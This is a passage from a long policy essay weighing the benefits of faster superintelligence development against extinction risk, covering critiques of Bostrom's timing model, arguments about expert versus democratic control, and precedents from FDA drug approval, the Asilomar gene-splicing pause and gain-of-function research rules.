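Some objections apply even if only living people count. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, pointed out in the same online discussion that people want more than healthy years for themselves. They also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and the world they live in to be one they understand. Bostrom's model includes none of these wishes. He replies that concern for family can favor either speed or delay, because people who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake also have parents who need cures soon. That may be true within a family, but the wish for humanity to continue isn't offset in this way, and Bostrom leaves it to an analysis he hasn't yet written.

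Another reader noticed that Bostrom's simplest formula treats two choices as equal. One is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. The other is to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live that long. Almost everyone would reject the second, and the first seems worse in one respect, since it would probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The formula shows only when life expectancy rises, and there may be reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance. This answers the charge that he endorses the gamble, but it also means that a rise in life expectancy isn't enough to justify one.

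The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome, but another critic feared that whoever controls superintelligence might force large numbers of people into permanent servitude. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure in the simplest case would fall from 97% to 49%.

Häggström objects most strongly to the absence of consent. A surgeon operates on one patient, who has agreed to the risk, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who hadn't agreed. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Someone who thinks that only wellbeing matters might reply that these people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström calls that a kind of paternalism. He accepts that requiring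 everyone's consent would amount to a total ban, which even he finds excessive, so he would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom had already answered a similar complaint from Kulveit. He wrote that the patient makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still work out the odds to help the patient choose. The same analysis could inform a vote, a treaty or a company's decision. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result.

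Häggström suspects that people will use it that way regardless. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would follow from a single moral view. Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, but he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. When Kulveit predicted that others would quote the paper carelessly, Bostrom agreed this was plausible. The abstract soon circulated without the rest of the paper, for example in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution. The abstract mentions the "person-affecting stance" but doesn't explain that this leaves out future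 generations.

A majority vote would meet much of Häggström's objection, but it wouldn't give everyone a date they could accept. Half the world's people are in their early thirties or younger, and most of them have time to wait. If adults voted only for their own interests, younger people with decades left would probably outvote a 90-year-old who wanted to take the gamble. The 90-year-old, like the woman with a fatal illness mentioned earlier, would not have agreed to the delay.

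## Why not leave the weighing to a small group of experts?

If no launch date suits everyone, somebody still has to choose one or leave the choice to the labs. Experts in AI, medicine and risk are the obvious candidates. They could study the surveys, run models like Jones's and Bostrom's, and tell the labs when to go ahead. Critics of technocratic governance doubt that such a group would know enough, that its expertise would give it authority over other people's values, and that it would represent the people at risk or put their interests before its own. These doubts call for different remedies, because more research could fill gaps in the experts' knowledge but couldn't give them the right to decide how much a future person counts.

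### What a panel can know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central board could plan an economy well, because much of the knowledge it would need is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. Such facts change daily, and most are lost when officials turn them into statistics. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

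A panel that set the pace of AI would face this problem when it tried to measure the benefits. A doctor may use a new model to catch a dangerous combination of drugs, and a graduate student may use it to follow up an odd result. Neither is likely to tell the panel, so it would have to work from broad averages, like those behind the earlier estimates of 800,000 to 41 million deaths from a year's delay.

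Hayek's argument is much weaker for extinction risk. He conceded that "a body of suitably chosen experts" may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, such as whether an AI system can copy itself to another computer, though somebody must still choose the experts. Prices also contain little information about a catastrophe that has never happened. Manufacturers lose money if they misjudge the supply of tin, but investors can't profit from correctly predicting that AI will kill everyone. A hospital has little reason to pay more for a system that is less likely to cause extinction, since its own purchase hardly changes the risk.

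Hayek gives a good reason to leave people free to find uses for AI, but not to expect markets to choose a safe limit on its power. His target was a single plan for the whole economy. A rule against training the most dangerous systems is more like a ban on a poison, and he accepted such bans elsewhere. Whoever set the limit would still have to guess how much good the banned systems would have done. Hayek also gives little support for letting the leading labs agree on a pace among themselves, since he called planning by organised industries a "halfway house" that few people like when they see it.

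In a project that ran for almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how well experts forecast political and economic events. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose power, keep it or strengthen its position at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10.

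The experts Tetlock studied were overconfident, and they forecast less accurately than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Statistical models did better still, as Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock also found that "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and readily change their minds, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. A government that filled a panel with the most famous voices on AI could easily end up with hedgehogs, because it is easier to become famous for one big idea than for many small ones.

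Most of those forecasts looked no more than five years ahead, whereas forecasts of extinction cover decades. *Long range subjective probability* describes a later test based on questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 and could not fully score until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Expertise can therefore help over 25 years, at least on a subject with some history to learn from, but superintelligence has no such history.

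The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts, partly because he left out easy questions that they would have answered well. The rules that beat the experts also extrapolate from the past, and there is no past record of human extinction to extrapolate from. Legislators and chief executives are no better at forecasting 2060, so Tetlock's results are a reason to distrust everyone's long-range forecasts. It makes more sense to ask experts for tests than for long-range forecasts. A radiologist can see that a bone is broken even if she can't say how long the patient will live. Similarly, an evaluator can find out whether a model helps a novice make nerve gas without predicting whether humanity will survive.

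But setting the pace of AI also raises questions that no test of a model can answer. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture on who should control nuclear weapons, Robert Dahl (1985) recalls the American decision to put several warheads on each missile. Many critics, relying on common sense and a feel for how the world works, predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder, and the Pentagon later proposed that both sides return to single-warhead missiles. A panel on AI would have to guess whether Chinese labs would respond to an American pause by slowing down or by catching up, and knowing how neural networks work wouldn't help it much.

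### Whose values count

Dahl called rule by a qualified elite "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*. He tested the idea on nuclear weapons, which seemed to suit it better than most subjects because the decisions are highly technical and a mistake could kill millions. But he saw no reason to think that weapons planners had better moral judgement than anyone else, and he suspected that their training might even weaken it.

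Dahl imagined a choice between two strategies. The first is likely to prevent nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes anyway, nearly all Americans die. The second is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of them. If the chance of war is 10% under the first and 40% under the second, each has an expected toll of about 10% of the population. Jones's planner, who cares only about each person's total chance of dying, would be indifferent between them. Someone who cares whether the country survives at all would much prefer the second. An expert can estimate the chances of war, but Dahl says there can be no "expert" answer to which strategy is better.

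Experts don't even apply their own values consistently. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a hypothetical disease that will kill 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same options are described by how many will die, most prefer the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. A panel's verdict on a pause might therefore depend on whether its staff described patients lost or people saved from extinction.

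The philosopher David Estlund grants the experts more than Dahl does. He accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some people know them better than others, as the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians explains. But he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule, and calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). If being right were enough, Catholics would be entitled to rule if Catholicism were true, and if they were powerful enough, they would also decide whether it was true.

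Estlund holds that political authority must rest on grounds that all reasonable people could accept, including those who are mistaken. Not every complaint counts, and he says in *Why Not Epistocracy?* that a man can't reject a government because it fails to make him king. But a reasonable person could easily distrust a panel led by Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50%, or one led by Yann LeCun, who puts it close to zero. *Authority and Expertise* adds the practical difficulty that obeying an expert makes sense only if it is easier to do reliably than judging the matter yourself, and different citizens may have reason to follow different experts.

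Estlund's test may be less decisive than it looks. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of his theory, argues that the theory doesn't rule out giving extra votes to the better educated. The test could also rule out majority rule, since a dying patient could reasonably reject a majority's decision to delay her cure. Estlund would answer that majority rule, unlike rule by a panel, at least doesn't require her to accept that others are wiser than she is, though that may be little comfort to her.

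Neither Dahl nor Estlund objects to the public using experts. Dahl distinguishes authority that people delegate and can take back from authority they give up for good. Voters or their representatives could decide how to count future people, how much weight to give the old and the sick, and how much risk to accept. Experts would then measure the risk and report which policy fits those decisions.

A small group of experts could do part of the weighing well. In Bostrom's model, counting future people as well as living ones can lengthen the best wait from eight months to about 28 years. Once someone has decided whom to count, experts can do the rest by measurement and arithmetic. They could also publish both answers and leave the choice to others.

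The word "safe" is harder to divide in this way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system would kill everyone if a lab released it. Evaluators have a test that catches 95% of deadly systems but fails 20% of harmless ones. They can make it stricter, so that it catches 99% of the deadly ones but fails 50% of the harmless ones.

| | Ordinary test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a system which passes is deadly | 0.7% | 0.2% |
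| Chance that the test holds back a harmless system | 20% | 50% |

The stricter test reduces the danger by about two-thirds but blocks many more systems that could have helped patients. Which test is better depends on how bad extinction is compared with a delay in cures. Evaluators answer that question when they pick a pass mark, even if they think they are only designing a test. They could report both columns and let an elected body choose, but a real evaluation involves hundreds of such choices, more than any legislature could review.

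Values also affect the estimates. Someone has to decide whether to measure extinction alone or to include permanent disempowerment, and how to average estimates that differ widely. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from how bad it would be. They concede that risk analysis will always be partly "subjective and value-laden", and ask researchers to state their assumptions. So the public can delegate most of the measurement, but only to experts who show which of their judgements others might have made differently.

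### Who the experts are

Cremer and Kemp also ask who makes these judgements at present. They were insiders when their paper appeared in 2021, with Cremer working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They describe a field that is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and depends heavily on a few very rich donors. One of these donors, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021.

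They argue that the field's best-known work also shares an unusual set of beliefs, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that technology will turn humans into something better with the views that we should create as much total wellbeing as possible and that effects on the distant future matter most. Few people hold even one of these beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the view about total wellbeing.

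These beliefs affect what the field counts as a disaster. Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk covers anything that permanently prevents humanity from reaching technological maturity, roughly the highest level of technology that is physically possible. If people lived in peace and equality for a billion years without major new technology, that would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. His estimate covers more than extinction, but news reports often presented it as the chance that humans die out.

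A panel drawn from this field wouldn't necessarily be too cautious. If its members count a permanent halt to technology as a catastrophe, they have a strong reason to avoid one. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord ranks AI as the largest risk but favours research on making advanced AI safe over delaying it or putting it under democratic control. A patient who fears that such experts would withhold cures forever may have less reason to worry than someone who never wanted superintelligence at all.

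In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue more broadly that calculations about enormous numbers of future people look neutral but leave out values that are hard to count, such as dignity and rights. They also think this reasoning suits AI companies, because it directs attention to distant dangers that place no burden on the companies today. They cite a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

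Some of this criticism is less convincing now. A pause or a ban on superintelligence would cost AI companies a great deal. Worry about extinction also doesn't depend on counting people not yet born, as Jones's case for spending on safety showed. The survey of AI researchers found that worry well beyond the few institutes that Cremer and Kemp describe.

A narrow group can also be right. The first people to campaign against slavery were a small minority in their own countries, and climate scientists are not a random sample of humanity. Outsiders can check an argument without resembling the person who made it. They can rerun Jones's model with different values, as harsimony did, or find a mistake in the code, as Tom Houlden did in his own code.

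A small group of experts works best when the argument is written down and the disagreement is about a particular step. It works less well when a forecast rests on a general sense of how the world works, as in the earlier project that brought worried experts and sceptics together. Cremer and Kemp cite research suggesting that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of individually stronger but similar thinkers, though a varied group can still share a mistake. The gap between specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament suggests that a government that appoints only one kind of expert may settle the answer before the panel meets.

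### What experts stand to gain or lose

Even well-chosen experts may not say what they think. When Cremer and Kemp circulated their paper, some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, according to Cremer, because they feared that criticising leading figures would cost them funding. Others privately thanked the pair for saying what they didn't dare to write. A commenter from Open Philanthropy replied that whoever had predicted retaliation didn't speak for the organisation, and other funders offered to pay for critical work.

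A researcher who fears losing a grant may stay silent whether or not the fear is justified. This makes agreement among experts weaker evidence than it seems. If ten researchers who depend on the same donor all say that the risk is high, an outsider can't tell how many reached that view independently. The same goes for ten employees of an AI lab who all say the risk is low.

Experts face other pressures besides money. Dahl quotes the mathematician John Kemeny, who led the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Kemeny met distinguished scientists whose beliefs bordered on religion. He thought they damaged their own reputations by claiming certainty about things they knew were only slight possibilities. An expert who has warned for twenty years that AI will kill everyone, or insisted that it can't, would find it embarrassing to change her mind.

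Roger Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, cites the Covid years as an example of what happens when people with such incentives hold power. He argues that governments and expert bodies justified extreme measures with worst-case models, treated dissent as immoral and rarely admitted mistakes. He expects them to behave the same way out of fear of AI, and to impose emergency controls that outlast the emergency. He says private firms at least face lawsuits, competitors and damage to their reputations.

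Bate's essay appeared with the Brownstone Institute, which opponents of lockdowns founded. It asserts that the pandemic measures went too far, but it doesn't weigh the deaths they may have prevented. Trust in scientists did fall in the United States during the pandemic, though, and a panel that many people distrust will struggle to enforce a long pause even if its reasons are good. Cremer and Kemp, who take extinction much more seriously than Bate seems to, share his worry about emergency powers. They cite researchers who found that natural disasters killed more people where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for each disaster's size and severity.

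Companies' incentives aren't good enough for this to be a good argument for leaving AI to them. A lab's executives have shares, rivals and reputations to think about, and politicians have donors and elections. Nobody involved is disinterested, so it is more useful to ask who would notice a mistake and whether anyone could still correct it.

Lawsuits and competition can correct a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not a system that kills everyone. If an expert panel wrongly approves such a system, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. If it wrongly blocks a safe system, a later panel can lift the block, but patients the system could have saved will have died in the meantime. Those patients may never have known they could have been saved, and regulators easily overlook that kind of harm.

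A mistaken pause is therefore easier to reverse than extinction, provided someone outside the panel can end the pause. Bate's warning is most useful on this point. Dahl observed that in the authoritarian governments of his century, where nobody outside could remove the rulers, subordinates told them what they wanted to hear. No such government had found a reliable way to choose good guardians or dismiss bad ones. A panel whose powers expire unless a legislature renews them, and which has to publish its evidence and dissents, would avoid the worst of this. Other people could then find the mistakes it would still make.

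### Which kinds of control survive

Dahl, Estlund, and Cremer and Kemp object to experts who choose values for everyone else and answer to nobody. Their objections would be much weaker if a legislature set the acceptable level of risk, asked several groups of experts to measure the actual risk, and could overrule or replace them. The experts would still make hidden value judgements, but the legislature could demand that they disclose these judgements.

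Only Hayek's argument counts against central control no matter who is in charge. Elected politicians know no more than scientists do about what AI is worth to a particular doctor or patient. This is a good reason to limit only the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe and leave people free to use the rest, but a much weaker reason to have no limit. Tetlock's results count against any plan, public or private, that depends on an accurate forecast for 2060. Bad incentives affect everyone who might make the decision, including the labs.

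So the case against handing this choice to a few experts is strong, but it doesn't show that development should go ahead by default.

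## How have expert bodies weighed cures against danger before?

Experts have several times had to weigh new treatments against dangers they couldn't measure. American drug regulators do it with every new medicine. Molecular biologists did it in the 1970s, when they learned to move genes between species. Since 2014 US officials have done it with research that makes viruses and bacteria more dangerous. Their records are evidence of which mistakes experts make and who corrects them.

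### Drug approval

In 1960 the FDA gave a newly hired medical officer, Frances Kelsey, an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries. The law required companies to show that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. It also let a drug go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, so Kelsey had to keep objecting. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and held out against constant pressure from the company, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The company never sold it in the United States, though about 20,000 Americans took it in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes as an unregulated trial.

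The scandal helped Congress pass a law in 1962 that reversed the default. A company now had to wait for the FDA's approval and provide "substantial evidence" that its drug worked, as an FDA historian explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The evidence requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. One stubborn reviewer had kept it off under the earlier, weaker law.

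In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the first estimate of how much the 1962 law had harmed patients. He projected how many new drugs companies would have introduced if earlier trends had continued, and compared this with the number they did introduce (Mulligan, 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*). He estimated that the law cut the number from 41 a year to 16. The number also fell by 54% relative to Britain, so a worldwide shortage of good ideas can't explain most of the drop.

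That would be no loss if the missing drugs were useless, but Peltzman found few signs that the law had removed bad drugs. Drugs that the American Medical Association judged ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after 1962 than before, and new drugs as a whole kept their sales no better than earlier ones had. He concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

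This is good evidence that the law slowed innovation, but weaker evidence that it left patients worse off. Peltzman judged drugs partly by whether doctors kept prescribing them. Doctors can prescribe a useless drug for decades because many patients recover anyway, and controlled trials are designed to catch this mistake.

Even so, regulators have a reason to be slower than patients would like. If an official approves a drug that maims people, newspapers print photographs of the victims and Congress asks who approved it, but if she holds back a drug that would have saved as many people, their families usually believe that nothing could have been done. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for refusing a drug, and a reviewer who approved a good heart drug six months early would be unlikely to receive one. An honest official who wants to keep her job will therefore tend to ask for another study.

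The FDA has been slow to approve even generic drugs, which are copies of medicines it has already found to be safe and effective, so a long review protects few people. Congress told the agency to decide on each application within 180 days, but Mulligan reports that by 2015 the median approval took 42 months. In 2017 Scott Gottlieb, who had publicly criticised the delays, took over the agency, and Congress told it to give priority to drugs with few competitors. Approvals then rose from 54 a month to 73.

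AIDS patients forced a larger correction because they knew they were waiting for treatment. In the 1980s most expected to die within a few years and could name the experimental drugs they wanted. In October 1988 more than a thousand activists, many from the group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some had taught themselves enough about clinical trials to argue with the scientists who ran them, and later joined the committees that planned government trials. Officials gave some patients access to experimental drugs outside trials. In 1992 the FDA began approving drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a rise in immune cells, if the company agreed to confirm the benefit later.

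Fast approval had drawbacks too. The first AIDS drug, AZT, reached patients in 1987, but a large European trial found in 1993 that infected people who started it before they had symptoms gained no lasting benefit. Some activists then asked the FDA to demand bigger trials before it approved the next class of drugs. The agency still approved those drugs quickly, starting in late 1995, and American AIDS deaths fell by more than 40% between 1996 and 1997 as doctors began to use them in combination. The activists' worry was sensible, but waiting would have killed many people.

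Most of the people who would lose from a delay in advanced AI can't campaign as the AIDS patients did, because they aren't ill yet. AI companies may lobby for speed instead, but for their own reasons.

### How often should a regulator be wrong?

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake, approving a useless drug or rejecting a good one. With a trial of a given size, making either mistake rarer makes the other more common. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass, whatever disease it is meant to treat. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) instead calculates what that chance should be, based on the harm each mistake does. It uses Bayesian decision analysis, which weighs each mistake by its probability and harm and picks the rule with the lowest expected harm.

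An earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the method in detail. It measures the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 to 1:

c₂ = (D + Y)/(D + N)

D is the number of people the disease kills each year, N is the number living with it, and Y is the years they live with its effects, weighted by how bad those effects are. The result is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Prostate cancer counts as mild because many more men live with it than die of it and good treatments exist. The harm from a useless drug, c₁, is 0.07 for every disease, based on the average harm that medical treatment does to patients.

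A trial compares people who take the drug with people who don't and produces a score. If the drug does nothing, the score will be near zero. If it works, the score will be near some higher number d, which increases with the size of the trial. The regulator approves the drug if the score exceeds a pass mark, λ. If the drug is equally likely to work or not, expected harm is lowest when

λ = d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d

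If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark lies halfway between the scores expected from a useless drug and a good one. A more severe disease lowers the pass mark, because rejecting a good drug then does more harm.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also choose the size of the trial, since a longer trial delays a good drug for everyone. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes d about 2.8 and the pass mark about 0.6. A useless drug would pass 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group and a pass mark of 2.25, and a useless drug would pass 1.2% of the time. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The table shows some of the 2015 results.

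| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Usual standard for any disease | | 2.5% |

The figure for HIV uses data from 2010, when good treatments existed. The disease would have scored far higher in 1988, so the same formula would have supported the activists' demand for a lower standard.

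Suppose companies test 200 drugs for pancreatic cancer in trials of the recommended size, and half the drugs work. Under the usual 2.5% standard, regulators would approve two or three useless drugs and reject 19 good ones. Under the 28% standard, they would approve 28 useless drugs and reject one good one. With the harms that Montazerhodjat and Lo assign to each mistake, the usual standard does almost five times as much damage as the 28% standard. Lo told Pharmalot that "there are desperate patients out there who view this differently than the regulators".

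The calculation leaves out some reasons for caution. It assumes every useless drug has average side effects, so it can't represent a drug like thalidomide, which did its worst harm to the children of women who took it while pregnant. It also omits the cost of twenty-eight useless drugs and the chance that they would keep people from taking the good ones.

Companies would also respond to a lower bar. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses a figure of roughly $200 million for the cost of a phase 3 trial. If approval would bring in $10 billion, even a 2.5% chance of approval for a worthless drug is worth $250 million, so a cynical company might run the trial. If the chance were 28%, the gamble would pay whenever approval was worth more than about $700 million. That analysis suggests looser standards for less lucrative drugs, because companies have less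 reason to gamble on them.

Regulators can use the same reasoning to set a standard for AI, but the harms are very different. A woman with pancreatic cancer who takes a bad drug mostly risks her own remaining months, while a regulator who approves a deadly AI system risks everyone's life, including the lives of people with no disease to cure. On the earlier estimate, delaying a system for a year would lose as many expected lives as a 0.07% chance of extinction. If that delay would remove any danger, the regulator should approve the system now only if its risk of causing extinction is below 0.07%.

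Both of the imaginary safety tests described earlier would be too weak, since systems that pass them still have a 0.7% or 0.2% chance of being deadly. But if a refusal meant a ten-year delay, the limit would be about 0.7%, and the ordinary test would be barely strict enough. A regulator therefore can't choose a sensible pass mark without knowing how long a rejected system would have to wait.

### Gene splicing and the scientists' own pause

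In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, another biologist, telephoned to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts what followed. Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, while it wrote the rules for such research, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he had unusually good access to the people and records.

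By 1973 new enzymes had made it much easier to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and Berg led the committee. In July 1974 the committee asked researchers throughout the world to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself inside cells.

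The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to end it. Berg chose the final list of guests. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, told them that hazards mattered more than benefits for this discussion, and the organisers had asked speakers to play down the benefits. So the scientists mainly discussed which experiments they could do safely, and how, and never really weighed cures against danger.

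The scientists at Asilomar knew more about genes than epidemics. When Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one panel which of them had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Their report proposed strict rules. Evidence presented at the meeting suggested that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium was unlikely to become dangerous, but the participants had little time to absorb it. Scientists didn't dismiss that danger until another meeting in 1977.

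The scientists also wanted to keep control. A letter from the group Science for the People argued that molecular biologists couldn't regulate this work wisely on their own, but the meeting never formally discussed it. Then a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and government rules that might follow an accident, which made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. On the last morning they voted to resume most of the work, with safeguards that grew stricter as the suspected danger rose. One was to use weakened organisms that would die outside the laboratory. Only four or five people voted against the plan, including James Watson, who had helped launch the pause.

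An NIH committee adopted the agreement as interim rules the next day, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. Scientists who broke them could lose their federal funding. The Press' *One city's concern* (1977) pointed out that the rules didn't bind private companies.

The people who lived near the laboratories had not agreed to the experiments. When Harvard planned a special facility for the work, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded hearings and voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked for a board to review them. In a memo for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he hadn't filled the board with biologists. Scientists disagreed about the danger, and he thought it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already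 made up their minds. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

Sullivan instead chose residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked with a hospital's board, a former mayor and an infectious-disease doctor. The residents could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for reports. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with extra precautions such as using weakened bacteria for all work in the second-highest class of laboratory. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reported that the biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the residents' work. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules also put laboratory technicians, who would be among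 the first to catch anything that escaped, on the universities' safety committees.

The city took half a year and used a citizens' board to reach almost the same answer as the experts. One benefit was that residents who distrusted the scientists saw people like themselves check the work. In *Dealing With Experts* (1977), Science for the People argued that researchers' careers depended on exploiting discoveries quickly, so their personal risks and benefits differed from those of most working people. The board's members had no such careers to protect. Their task was easier than that of a citizens' panel on AI would be, because they could start from detailed federal rules and examine a few laboratories in one city.

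NIH relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978, less than four years after Asilomar. That September, a team from Genentech and the City of Hope research centre had announced that bacteria could make human insulin. The FDA approved the insulin in 1982. The rules had hindered some of this work. A rival Harvard team, led by Walter Gilbert, went to a high-security British laboratory at Porton Down to work with the human insulin gene, and its experiment failed. The Genentech team faced lighter restrictions because it built its gene from chemicals.

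The delay to insulin probably caused few deaths, since diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cows. A similar delay could have caused more for a disease with no treatment. But the scientists had set up rules that they could loosen as evidence came in, and they did. Parts of the system remained long after its founders' fears had faded. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove red tape for low-risk research.

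### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some scientists make a virus or bacterium deadlier or easier to spread, to learn which natural strains might cause the next pandemic and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent. Both sides say they are protecting people from disease, which makes this research a closer parallel to advanced AI than most drugs are.

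In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. NIH soon let several projects resume because it considered them important for public health. Over the next three years, a federal advisory board held hearings and consultants produced a long study of risks and benefits. Scientists remained divided.

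The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a review framework. A panel at the health department would assess whether the benefits of the most worrying proposals justified the risks before they received money. The weak point was that the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to send it to the panel. Only a handful of projects reached the panel in the first few years, and the department kept the reviewers' names secret. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the system was catching the dangerous experiments.

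Covid-19 made the argument much more heated, because some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and called for a stricter policy. Agencies halted 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some antibody research stopped too, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The tuberculosis and antibody projects were poor targets for a rule meant to prevent pandemics, and tuberculosis kills over a million people a year.

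The new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment if they could seriously harm society. It also bans funding for creating "mirror" organisms, microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. Nobody has made one, but in theory they could threaten all life on Earth. The mirror-organism ban is the closest parallel discussed here to a ban on superintelligence, since officials forbade funding for something that doesn't exist because the worst case would be irreversible.

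Borderline projects go to a single new review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days and publish a yearly summary of its work. This fixes part of the 2017 problem, although the funding agencies still set up the body and make the final decision. Researchers who fail to report banned work can lose federal money for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work or most purely computational research, including models that design new organisms. The 2025 suspensions continue until the new reviews are in place and agencies have issued detailed guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

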